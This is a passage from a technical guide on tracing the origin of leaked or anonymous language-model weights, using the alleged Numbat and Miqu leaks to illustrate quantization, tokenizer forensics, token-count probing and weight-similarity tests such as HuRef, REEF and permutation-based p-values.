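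The first shard contains 142 tensors, which at 10 gigabytes would average 70 megabytes each. An expert usually consists of three matrices, each of which would take only about 18 megabytes. The shard must therefore include some much larger tensors, such as the vocabulary table, or combine several experts in single tensors. The tensor names would show which.

This arithmetic is weak evidence of a real leak, because a forger can choose the shapes first and compute everything else from them. Uploading 7.72 terabytes of noise takes about 17 hours on a one-gigabit connection.

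The uploader offered four reasons to believe the claim:

- Numbat was a known Anthropic codename. Anthropic had accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code but not Claude's weights. The uploader quoted a comment from the code about removing a section when numbat launches, but gu-log's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) had quoted the same comment on 1 April. *Inside Claude Code* also named Numbat as an unreleased model. Seven months later, anyone could have used the name.
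- The architecture matched what one would expect of Anthropic's next model. But Anthropic doesn't publish its models' architectures, so this compares the files with the uploader's own guess.
- The tensors were internally consistent, and the 4-bit values survived unpacking and repacking exactly. Any correct NVFP4 program gives this result, even on random numbers, because a value that has already been rounded doesn't change when a program rounds it again. The uploader also said that the values were within the expected rounding bounds. Checking that requires the original weights, which the uploader said had never left Anthropic's cluster.
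- File sizes and tensor counts agreed across all the shards. A script that generated the files would make them agree too.

The uploader's explanation for the format is odd but possible: Anthropic's staff supposedly converted checkpoints to NVIDIA's NVFP4 format to test them on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A chip can benefit from smaller files even if it doesn't calculate in 4 bits. For example, Modular's *fp4_dequant* keeps the weights packed in memory on Apple's M5 chip and expands them to 16 bits just before use.

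The uploader also warned that the model had received no training in how to converse. That would explain rambling or ignored questions, but not a loss near 11.78, which is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the 131,072 tokens in Numbat's supposed vocabulary. A loss around 2 would show that the files held a trained model. Connecting that model to Anthropic would still require other evidence, because the codename had been public since the spring.

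### Quantization on a small block

Numbat's format discards most of the detail in each weight, as every 4-bit format must. NVFP4 handles weights in blocks of 16, but eight are enough to show the steps:

0.120, −0.047, 0.013, 0.071, −0.004, 0.029, −0.098, 0.055

An NVFP4 code can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. The program finds the largest weight in the block, ignoring signs, and divides it by 6 to get the scale. Here the scale is 0.120 ÷ 6 = 0.02. (Real files also round the scale, which this example ignores.) The program then divides every weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value on the list. To use the model, software multiplies the rounded values by the scale.

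| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Rounded | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.120 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| −0.047 | −2.35 | −2 | −0.040 | +0.007 |
| 0.013 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.010 | −0.003 |
| 0.071 | 3.55 | 4 | 0.080 | +0.009 |
| −0.004 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| 0.029 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 0.030 | +0.001 |
| −0.098 | −4.90 | −4 | −0.080 | +0.018 |
| 0.055 | 2.75 | 3 | 0.060 | +0.005 |

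The squared errors add up to 0.000505 and the squared weights to 0.035305. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives 0.12, so the typical error is about 12 percent of the typical weight. In return, a full block of 16 weights takes 9 bytes instead of the 32 it takes at 16 bits per weight.

A model can tolerate an error of 12 percent in its weights because each number a layer produces is a sum over thousands of weights, and many of the errors cancel. NVIDIA compared its 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 with scores for the 8-bit version. The score fell from 85 to 84.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and from 81 to 80.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 4-bit version scored higher, 91.3 against 89.

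Quantization can also add behaviour that the original model didn't have. According to the notes to Behemoth-128B-v3, its low-bit versions occasionally produce stray tokens in foreign scripts when the settings allow very unlikely tokens. An analyst could easily mistake these for a clue to the developer's country. The stray tokens disappear when the settings discard the least likely tokens, so it is worth repeating the test that way before drawing any conclusion.

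### What is lost and what survives

Changing the file format and quantizing the weights often happen in one step, but they destroy different things.

| Evidence | After a change of format only | After quantization to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Lost | Lost |
| Low-order bits of each weight | Kept | Lost wherever the program rounds |
| Original data type | Usually kept | Lost for the quantized tensors |
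| File metadata, such as notes and tensor order | Often lost | Often lost |
| Optimizer state | Usually lost | Lost |
| Tensor shapes | Kept, though names and layout may change | Kept, once unpacked |
| Vocabulary | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Large-scale structure of the weights | Kept | Mostly kept |
| Behaviour | Kept, if the conversion is correct | Close to the original |

The *optimizer state* is the set of running averages that training software keeps so that it can resume after a stop. A common method stores two averages for each weight, which at 4 bytes each would take about 110 terabytes for 13.7 trillion weights. Developers rarely publish this data, so anyone who holds it probably had access to the training system or a backup of it. Numbat's uploader said the optimizer state had stayed on the cluster along with the 16-bit weights. This would be expected if the files were a real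 copy made for testing, but a forger could also give this explanation for not having the data.

A developer could hide an identifier in the low-order bits of the weights without affecting the model, but quantization would erase it. Large singular values are much harder to erase because they come from patterns spread over millions of weights, and the rounding errors are mostly uncorrelated with those patterns.

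Conversion doesn't always change the whole model. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro · NVFP4-FP8 · MTP* requantizes the experts of a 1.6-trillion-weight model but keeps one block, which helps the model predict several tokens ahead, byte for byte the same as in DeepSeek's release. Hashes of whole files wouldn't reveal this, but hashes of the block's individual tensors would match exactly and link the conversion to its source. An analyst should look first at the tensors that converters tend to leave unchanged, such as the vocabulary table and the output layer.

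### Why converting Miqu back restored nothing

Miqu reached the public only as quantized GGUF files. Most tools for training and merging expect 16 bits per weight, so 152334H converted the files to that size. The maker of the 103-billion-weight merge then published it as GGUF files again, some at only 2 or 3 bits per weight, which meant that some weights had been rounded twice.

The 16-bit version looks more like an original, but it contains no more information than the leaked files. In the worked example, the restored weight 0.080 could have come from any number between 0.07 and 0.10. Writing it with 16 bits records the 0.080 more precisely but does not recover the original 0.071. It also makes the file much bigger, since seventy billion weights take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, compared with about 39 at NVFP4's rate.

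An analyst can often spot a file that was expanded from a 4-bit model. A 4-bit code has at most 16 possible values, so each block of the expanded model contains at most 16 different numbers, however many weights the block has. Weights straight from training at 16 bits have no such limit. If a supposed original checkpoint shows this pattern throughout, someone quantized it earlier, and a less damaged copy may exist. Further training blurs the pattern because it moves the weights off these few values.

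Mistral had the better copy of Miqu. Among the public files, the leaked GGUFs with the most bits per weight are closest to that copy, so they are the ones to test. The 16-bit version is useful when a tool can't read GGUF, provided the analyst records that its extra bits came from the conversion.

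## Tokenizer, vocabulary and chat template

Conversion usually preserves a model's vocabulary, the full list of its tokens. Developers build this list from text they choose, so it often contains clues to their identity.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most developers build the vocabulary with *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). BPE splits a training text into words and the words into bytes (single letters, in English). It counts every adjacent pair, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. If the text contains "the" five times, "hen" four times and "then" three times, the first new token is "he", which occurs 12 times.

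| Merge | Counts before the merge | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 12, t+h 8, e+n 7 | he |
| 2 | t+he 8, he+n 7 | the |
| 3 | he+n 4, the+n 3 | hen |
| 4 | the+n 3 | then |

If the developer stops after two merges, the vocabulary has six tokens: the four letters, "he" and "the". The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them, so "then" becomes "the" + "n".

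A slightly different text gives a different list of merges. With one fewer "the" and two more "hen"s, the second merge is he+n, by 9 occurrences to 7, and "then" becomes "t" + "hen". Real tokenizers learn tens of thousands of merges or more. Two developers training tokenizers independently on different text would almost never get the same list, so a match means that at least one of them reused an existing tokenizer.

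Tokenizer reuse can be partial. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Mixture Inference* that the first 100,000 merges in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 are those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, followed by 27,744 that Meta added. An analyst should therefore compare an unknown merge list with every published one, starting from the top, and note where they first differ.

Developers also add special tokens by hand, such as one that marks the end of a text, and choose the vocabulary's size. Size is more useful for ruling models out than for identifying them. Llama 2 and the early Mistral models both have 32,000 tokens, although the lists differ. Numbat, the alleged Anthropic leak, has 131,072 tokens. That number is a power of two and about the size of Mistral NeMo's vocabulary, so the size alone is not evidence for or against Anthropic being the developer.

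### Inferring the training mix from the merge list

Even if the merge list is new, its order shows roughly what kind of text the developer used to train the tokenizer. According to Hayase and colleagues, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination that is very common in code and rare elsewhere.

Their method turns each merge into an inequality. Take a tokenizer trained on a mix of English and code, with α the share of English, and these invented counts per 1,000 characters:

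| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t+h | 30 | 5 |
| i+n | 22 | 8 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |

If the first merge is t+h, that pair must have been at least as common in the mix as the semicolon pair, so 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 20(1 − α), which gives α ≥ 0.333. If the semicolon pair comes next, ahead of i+n, then 20(1 − α) ≥ 22α + 8(1 − α), which gives α ≤ 0.353. These two merges alone put the English share, α, between 33 and 35 percent.

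With real data the inequalities conflict slightly, because the analyst has only samples of similar text. Hayase and colleagues therefore allowed some violation of each inequality and used a solver to find the mix with the smallest total violation.

They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixes, 100 for each setting, and measured the error as the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error. For 112 languages it was −7.69, so the estimated share of a language was typically off by about 0.014 percentage points. For programming languages it was between −6.0 and −6.5, or at most about 0.1 points. Five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, were harder to separate because they share most of their words. The error for these was −3.74, or about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guessing.

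An outside analyst will probably do worse than the language figures suggest. When the team used Wikipedia to estimate pair counts for tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 percentage points to 1.7 (−7.66 to −3.53 on the log scale). That is still accurate enough to distinguish a tokenizer trained mostly on code from one trained mostly on English.

Estimates of the text used to train commercial tokenizers include 63 percent code for GPT-3.5 and 39 percent non-English text for GPT-4o. The models themselves may have been trained on a different mix. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of LLaMA's training data, but the estimate from the merge list was 23.1 percent, and the researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate collection. The mix can show a developer's goal, such as building a model for many languages, but several developers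 may share that goal.

### Rare tokens and particular datasets

Rare tokens can be more specific evidence of a developer's sources, because a string that is rare in general text becomes a token only if some source repeats it often. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a model with published training data, to single files. One of these tokens, "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for a kind of Swiss German, came from a file that listed Wordle solutions by dialect. A company that finds its internal project names among a leaked model's tokens has a serious lead on where the model came from.

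*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) was the first study to test whether a tokenizer can be used to tell if a given dataset was in its training text. It found tokens distinctive enough for such a test in OpenAI's o200k vocabulary and in DeepSeek-R1's. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026) refined the test in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*. They split the dataset into tokens with the tokenizer being tested, measured what share of those tokens were rare, and compared the result with those from tokenizers they had trained without the dataset.

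Jain and colleagues argue that merge order adds almost nothing to attribution once the analyst knows which rare tokens exist. This is compatible with the work on data mixes, because a single dataset can add a rare string to the vocabulary without noticeably changing the order of the common merges.

The refined test was more accurate overall than the best earlier one and needed 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96. But with false alarms limited to 1 percent, it sometimes did worse than the earlier test, mainly with small vocabularies. That weakness matters because an accusation needs a low rate of false alarms. The analyst also has to train the comparison tokenizers by the same procedure as the developer, and may have to guess that procedure for a leaked model.

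### Tokens the model barely learned

Developers often train the tokenizer before the model, on a smaller collection of text. If a string is common in that text but nearly absent from the model's training data, the vocabulary contains a token the model never learned to use. People call these *glitch tokens* because they can cause strange output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-2's vocabulary.

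Land and Bartolo find barely used tokens by examining the weights. Each token has an *embedding*, a row of numbers that represents it inside the model. In most models, training updates the input row only when the token appears, while a routine step called weight decay shrinks the row towards zero. The row for a barely used token therefore ends up with a small *norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

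Some models use a single table for both input and output, and there the researchers use direction instead. Training pushes the rows of all unused tokens the same way. If u is the average row of some tokens that are certainly unused, and e is the row under test, the measure is

1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

and a value near zero suggests that the token is unused too. The researchers then take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and prompt the model to repeat each one. They count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1 percent or more. Typically 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary fails.

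On OLMo, whose training data is public, these measures closely followed how often each token appeared in training. But they depend on how the developer trained the model. One version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so short rows were not a useful sign. A commenter on *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post about OpenAI's open-weight models, similarly objected that many factors affect the norm and that it should not be treated as conclusive on its own.

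Under-trained tokens are useful for attribution because they depend on the model's training as well as on its tokenizer. GPT-J comes from a different developer than GPT-2 but uses the same tokenizer, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Derivatives can inherit under-trained tokens. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model built on Mistral 7B, shares some of that model's under-trained tokens, and the Japanese tokens that Rakuten added form a separate cluster when plotted.

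The test also works, less precisely, on models whose weights are secret. After the Miqu leak, Land and Bartolo asked Mistral's hosted models to repeat suspicious strings. Mistral Medium failed to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models, while Mistral Large failed on those typical of Mixtral and Mistral's small model. This supports the link between Miqu and Mistral Medium that Mensch left vague in his post, but it suggests a common origin in Llama 2, not that the two were the same checkpoint.

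### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o and has kept it through GPT-5. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the vocabulary's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts classed 773, or 46.6 percent, as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography sites. The share was 1.00 percent for Alibaba's Qwen, 0.25 percent for Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and 0.17 percent for DeepSeek, where a fine-tuned model did the labelling. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens.

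Chinese spam among the tokens is therefore poor evidence that a model's developer is Chinese. If anything, it suggests a non-Chinese developer, probably because the Chinese developers had cleaned their Chinese text more carefully.

An analyst can also use these tokens to test a hidden model. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0 percent of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 54.2 percent of the polluted ones, while GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated every token in both groups. A model that handles ordinary Chinese well but often fails to repeat the polluted tokens very likely uses OpenAI's newer vocabulary. Another developer could still have made the model, because OpenAI has published the tokenizer.

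BPE creates tokens for frequent strings first, so a token's number roughly indicates its frequency. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how common the spam was in the training data. They estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, a figure only OpenAI could check.

### Counting tokens through an interface

Online services usually bill by the token and report how many tokens each request contained. An analyst can use these counts to tell tokenizers apart by choosing strings for which the counts differ. In the toy example above, the tokenizer with "the" counts "the" as one token and "hen" as two, and the tokenizer with "hen" does the reverse. Both count "then" as two tokens, so that string cannot distinguish them.

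The token count a service reports includes the chat template and any hidden instructions, so the analyst has to subtract them. In an example from *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), a service reports 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant", so the extra word added 4 tokens.

Davedean used this method on Pony Alpha, a model that appeared under a code name in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Davedean sent 17 strings and compared the counts with those from four public tokenizers. These are some of the results:

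| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, world! | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Eight Chinese characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| GLM's special opening markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches out of 17 | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The plain English greeting didn't help distinguish the tokenizers, since every one split it into 4 tokens. The rows for digits and opening markers are the most informative. A tokenizer that includes a marker as a special token encodes it as one token, while any other tokenizer splits it into several.

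Davedean correctly concluded that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5, but the counts suggested only that its tokenizer was very like GLM-4's. Davedean inferred that the model was GLM-5 from reports that its release was near. Davedean also took the emoji mismatch as a sign of an updated tokenizer, and so of a newer model. That was reasonable, but a match would also have counted in favour of GLM.

An analyst can also compare two services without having either tokenizer. If T(s) is the length in tokens of a service's hidden text and T(u) is the length of the user's message, the service reports T(s) + T(u). If two services use the same tokenizer, T(u) cancels and their counts differ by T(s₁) − T(s₂) for every message. According to Xi (2026), *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, this works only if each service's hidden text stays fixed and ends in a marker that keeps it from merging with the message, and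 each service reports its count honestly.

A constant difference between two models' token counts on a few short messages proves little. When Xi compared the anonymous model Ox Alpha with known ones, the difference stayed constant to within two tokens on short prompts for three models from unrelated developers. With longer texts included, the difference for one of the three ranged from 69 to 77 tokens. Xi therefore requires long passages in at least two languages and accepts only a perfectly constant difference.

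That rule will miss some related models. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent 30 texts to each model in a pair and scored the pair by the share of texts that gave the most common difference in token count. A cutoff of 0.725 correctly classified all 12 pairs as same-family or different-family. Chen then tested the same cutoff on 12 new pairs, but only six gave usable results, mainly because services limited requests or left out the counts. The cutoff correctly rejected both unrelated pairs but recognized only two of the four related ones, missing a pair of Qwen3.8 versions and a pair of DeepSeek V4 versions.

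With so few pairs, the error rates are very uncertain, but the two misses show that models in one family can give different counts. A match is evidence that two models share a tokenizer and wrap requests in a similar way, but their weights may still differ.

A dishonest service can report false token counts. Xi served a Kimi model with counts forged to match a GLM model, and the count test accepted it as GLM. However, the model identified itself as Kimi when asked.

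Anthropic published a tokenizer for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. If leaked files for numbat included a tokenizer, an analyst could run a few hundred unusual strings through it and compare the token counts with those Anthropic's service reports for current models. Close agreement would suggest that whoever made the files had access to Anthropic's tokenizer. A mismatch would mean little, because a new model may use a new tokenizer.

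### Chat templates: the Miqu example

Chat templates differ even in their spacing. Mistral has changed its template several times, and its *Tokenization* lists the versions. All of them put a pair of bracketed markers around the user's message, but the first has a space on both sides of each marker and the latest has none. The markers were ordinary text in the first version, so the tokenizer split them into several pieces. Each marker has been a single control token since the second version.

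Miqu's uploader said the model used Mistral's chat format and gave an example in the model's description, *miqu 70b*. The example's spacing matches the first version of that format, used for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2's chat models use the same bracketed markers but repeat the start-of-text marker before every exchange, while the uploader's example has it only once. This difference slightly favoured Mistral.

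However, anyone can copy a template, and templates also pass from one model to the next. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* lists the same format for its 103-billion-parameter merge, although Mistral had no part in the merge. The vocabulary in Miqu's files was better evidence. Mistral's vocabulary includes many punctuation sequences that end in a carriage return, which help distinguish it from Llama 2's vocabulary of the same size. A model retrained from Llama 2 would normally keep Llama 2's tokens.

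To test whether a model was trained on a particular chat template, an analyst can format the same conversations with several templates and compare the loss on the replies. The template used in training should usually give the lowest loss. If the template's markers are control tokens, the analyst can also check whether their embeddings look trained. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, for example, explains that the company's open-weight models have tokens made specifically for its chat format. Miqu's format had no such tokens, so this check was not available.

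Trained control tokens don't prove who trained the model. Land and Bartolo found that some control tokens they expected to be unused had appeared in training, probably because guides and code on the web quote them.

### Borrowed and transplanted vocabularies

Developers commonly reuse each other's tokenizers. Microsoft's Phi-2 uses GPT-2's, OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's, and Qwen extended the one OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A matching tokenizer therefore narrows the search to the model family it came from and the developers who have reused it.

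A different tokenizer doesn't rule out a model family, because a developer can replace the vocabulary of a finished model. Goddard and Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, do this without further training. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their old embeddings. For each new token, the method approximates its embedding in the donor model as a weighted sum of up to 64 shared tokens' embeddings. It then applies the same weights to those tokens' embeddings in the model receiving the vocabulary.

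Replacing Mistral NeMo's vocabulary with Llama 3's lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.5 to 62.2 percent. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much further, from 55.9 to 14.6 percent. Mistral NeMo had learned numbers one digit at a time, while Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into groups of three. A transplant between two models that both use single digits lowered the mathematics score by only 5.6 percent. Unusually poor arithmetic in an otherwise capable model may therefore indicate a vocabulary swap, but normal arithmetic does not rule one out.

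*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, applied the method to three Qwen3 models, replacing their vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens with one of 49,000 designed for Portuguese. The new models' names still include "qwen", but someone who wanted to hide the parent could leave it out, and the tokenizer would no longer reveal it.

Embeddings are harder to disguise than the tokenizer file. A forger can make a token look unused by setting its embedding row to zero, but making a model handle a new token as well as its old ones normally takes training. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a common method that initializes each new token's embedding as the average of the embeddings of the pieces the old tokenizer split it into. If nobody trained the model afterwards, an analyst who suspects a particular parent model can recompute those averages and look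 for exact matches.

Further training would blur these traces and repair much of the damage, although the same paper cites evidence that replacing a tokenizer without losing quality takes extensive retraining. But a new vocabulary changes only the embeddings and the output layer. Right after the swap, all the other weights in the Tucano models were still Qwen3's, and anyone with a copy of Qwen3 could have compared them.

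## Comparing the weights with those of known models

An analyst can trace a model's lineage from its weights because each new base model normally starts training from different random values, even at the same company. A derivative starts from its parent's trained weights instead.

### Why relatives have similar weights

The simplest comparison treats each model's weights as one long list and calculates the *cosine similarity* of the two lists. The analyst multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the norm of each list. Identical lists score 1, and long lists of unrelated random numbers score close to 0.

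*HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B with those of other models. Ten models that other developers had built from it had similarity scores between 0.9958 and 0.9998, including two that were trained on a further 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. Four models with the same architecture but different random starting weights scored between 0.0095 and 0.0151, including Llama 2, which Meta also made.

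Models that start from different random weights don't converge to similar weights just because they are trained on the same data. For *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens of training, the researchers' main tests still showed no sign that the models were related.

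Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, offer an explanation for why weights still match after further training. Many changes to a network's weights don't affect its output, such as rotating the space in which its layers exchange numbers. Training moves weights only in directions that affect the model's errors, so along the directions of these neutral changes, the weights keep their random starting values. The argument is exact only for idealized training, and AdamW, a very common training algorithm, doesn't quite satisfy its assumptions. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after trillions of tokens of further training.

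It is also hard to train the resemblance away without damaging the model. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty that pushed its weights away from their original direction. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.5 on eight benchmarks. With the penalty, it averaged 40.3 when its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, and 33.4 at 0.87, about what guessing would give.

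### Why direct comparison can fail

Anyone can reorder a model's *hidden units*, along with their weights, without changing what the model does. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and passes the result through further weights to the next layer. That layer adds up the contributions of all the units, and the sum is the same in any order.

Suppose a layer has two hidden units. The first has input weights 1 and 0 and output weight 2, and the second has input weights 0 and 1 and output weight −1. Listed unit by unit, the weights are (1, 0, 2, 0, 1, −1). With the units swapped, they are (0, 1, −1, 1, 0, 2). Both versions of the layer compute the same function, but the cosine similarity between the two lists is −4/7, or about −0.57.

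Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward units in each layer, and reordering them doesn't change the model's output. The number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits. In many models, someone can also double one set of weights leading into a unit and halve the weights leading out of it without changing the output.

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reordered Llama 2 in a similar way, and its cosine similarity with the original fell to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder the weights, so the problem arises mainly when someone wants to hide a model's origin.

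Direct comparison can also fail by accident. In the same experiments, a derivative of Llama 2 with 370 million tokens of fine-tuning scored 0.9985, but one with 1.8 billion tokens scored 0.025. Training alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop, given how well the Chinese models matched LLaMA. The cause is more likely a change in vocabulary size. If a developer adds one token, the embedding table gains a row, which shifts every later weight in the list. Comparing one matrix at a time is safer.

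### Products that don't depend on the order

HuRef avoids the ordering problem by multiplying matrices together so that any reordering cancels out. A layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part lets each token draw on earlier ones. Its matrices W_Q and W_K determine which tokens matter, and W_V and W_O determine what the model takes from them. The feed-forward part contains the hidden units, with W₁ leading in and W₂ leading out. If X holds the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens, HuRef's three *invariant terms* are:

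M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ

M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ

M_f = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

(The raised T means that rows and columns trade places.) Suppose someone disguises a model by reordering its embedding columns with a permutation P and mixing its attention weights with an invertible matrix C. To keep the output unchanged, X has to become XP, W_Q becomes P⁻¹W_QC, and W_K becomes P⁻¹W_KC⁻ᵀ. The first term is then

X P P⁻¹ W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ P P⁻¹ Xᵀ = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,

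because each disguising matrix meets its own inverse. The other two terms work the same way.

Zeng and colleagues built X from the embeddings of the 4,096 rarest tokens that still appeared in a large reference text, because later training changes those embeddings least. The ten LLaMA derivatives scored between 0.91 and 0.9995 on the terms, and the four unrelated models scored at most 0.032. A developer can also publish the terms without the weights, so outsiders could in principle check a leaked model against a secret one.

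HuRef is less reliable after heavy retraining. In Zhang and colleagues' tests for the REEF paper, Llama 2 scored 0.50 against a derivative given 13 billion tokens of further training and 0.23 against one given 700 billion. A score of 0.23 is low enough to be confused with a chance match, since two unrelated models, Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model, scored 0.38 in Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), *Who Built This Model?*

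Most derivatives have had much less training than that. On LeaFBench, a shared test set for such methods, Zhang and Goldstein report that HuRef classified 99.2 percent of pairs correctly. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, it identified 94.3 percent of the derivatives.

### Comparing internal representations

REEF compares the internal outputs of two models given the same texts. The analyst runs 200 short texts through both models and records the numbers that one layer, usually layer 18, produces for each text. This gives table X for one model and table Y for the other, with one row per text.

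The columns of X and Y don't correspond, and there may not even be the same number of them. REEF therefore compares the relationships between the texts. The matrix K_X = XXᵀ records how similar each pair of texts looks inside the first model, and K_Y does the same for the second. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how well these two matrices agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

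HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (m − 1)²

Here m is the number of texts, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is the cosine similarity of the two centred matrices. Reordering the columns of X, or multiplying X by a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

In the original experiments, REEF distinguished Llama 2's derivatives from unrelated models very well. The derivatives scored at least 0.99 after fine-tuning on up to 700 billion tokens, and at least 0.92 after pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. At layer 18, derivatives averaged 0.997 and unrelated models averaged 0.222.

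Later results are much worse. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned models from each of seven families, 14 in all, using the same layer and the same kind of texts. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718 and related pairs 0.843, and the two groups overlapped. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports only 0.816 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

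Part of the problem is that CKA counts each text's similarity to itself as agreement between models, and inside any model this is far greater than its similarity to other texts. Two tables of random numbers with n rows and d columns score about d/(d + n). With 200 rows, one per text, and 8,192 columns, that is 0.976, the same value Tang and colleagues found. A corrected version of the formula gave 0.001.

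Even with the correction, REEF didn't reliably separate related models from unrelated ones. Unrelated pairs still had an average similarity of 0.646, and Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers counted as unrelated, than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.685 against 0.674). The researchers' explanation is that models trained on similar text learn similar relationships from it. When they replaced all the weights in the seven base models with random ones, the average similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46.

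REEF may therefore detect similar training rather than shared weights. Its original tests included FuseLLM, which was trained to imitate the output probabilities of several models. REEF gave it similarity scores of 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, two of the models it imitated. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a success, but for someone tracing lineage it is closer to a false match. For a related model, FuseChat, the paper's three scores are identical to those of three pruned Llama models in the same table, which looks like a copying error. On LeaFBench, REEF classified 89.2 percent of pairs correctly but caught only 63.4 percent of derivatives at a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

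### A p-value for independence

A similarity score needs a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on which models the analyst used to set it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this dependence by calculating a *p-value*, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had independent random starts. Their calculation uses the fact that hidden units can be reordered without changing a model's output, which is also why comparing weights directly doesn't work.

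1. Choose any measure of similarity and calculate it for models A and B. It could be minus the distance between their weights.
2. Make T copies of A, each with its hidden units in a new random order. Every copy behaves exactly like A.
3. Calculate the similarity of each copy to B.
4. Count the copies that match B at least as well as A does. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (T + 1). (The full method breaks ties at random.)

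Random initialisation doesn't favour any position in the layer, and ordinary training applies the same rule to every unit. Reordering the units before training would therefore have the same effect as reordering them afterwards, so each scrambled copy of A is a model that A's developer was just as likely to end up with. If B is independent of A, A's actual order is no more likely than any other to match B best, so with 99 copies, A has a 1/100 chance of ranking first. If B descends from A, each unit in B still resembles the unit in the same position in A, and A matches B much better than the scrambled copies do.

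These p-values need no assumption about how B was made, so an analyst with an unknown model doesn't have to trust whoever made it. But with 99 copies the p-value can't go below 0.01, and making millions of copies would be slow. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with one in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then check whether the pairs are in order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

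r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. Suppose a layer has five units, and they pair up in order except that units 3 and 4 have changed places. Then Σd² = 2 and r = 0.9. Of the 120 possible pairings of five units, only five are this orderly or better, so p = 5/120, or 0.042. With thousands of units, even a weak tendency to pair up in order gives a tiny p-value.

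Finally, Fisher's method combines the layers' p-values by adding up their logarithms and comparing the total with what chance would give. For example, two layers with p = 0.05 each combine to p = 0.017.

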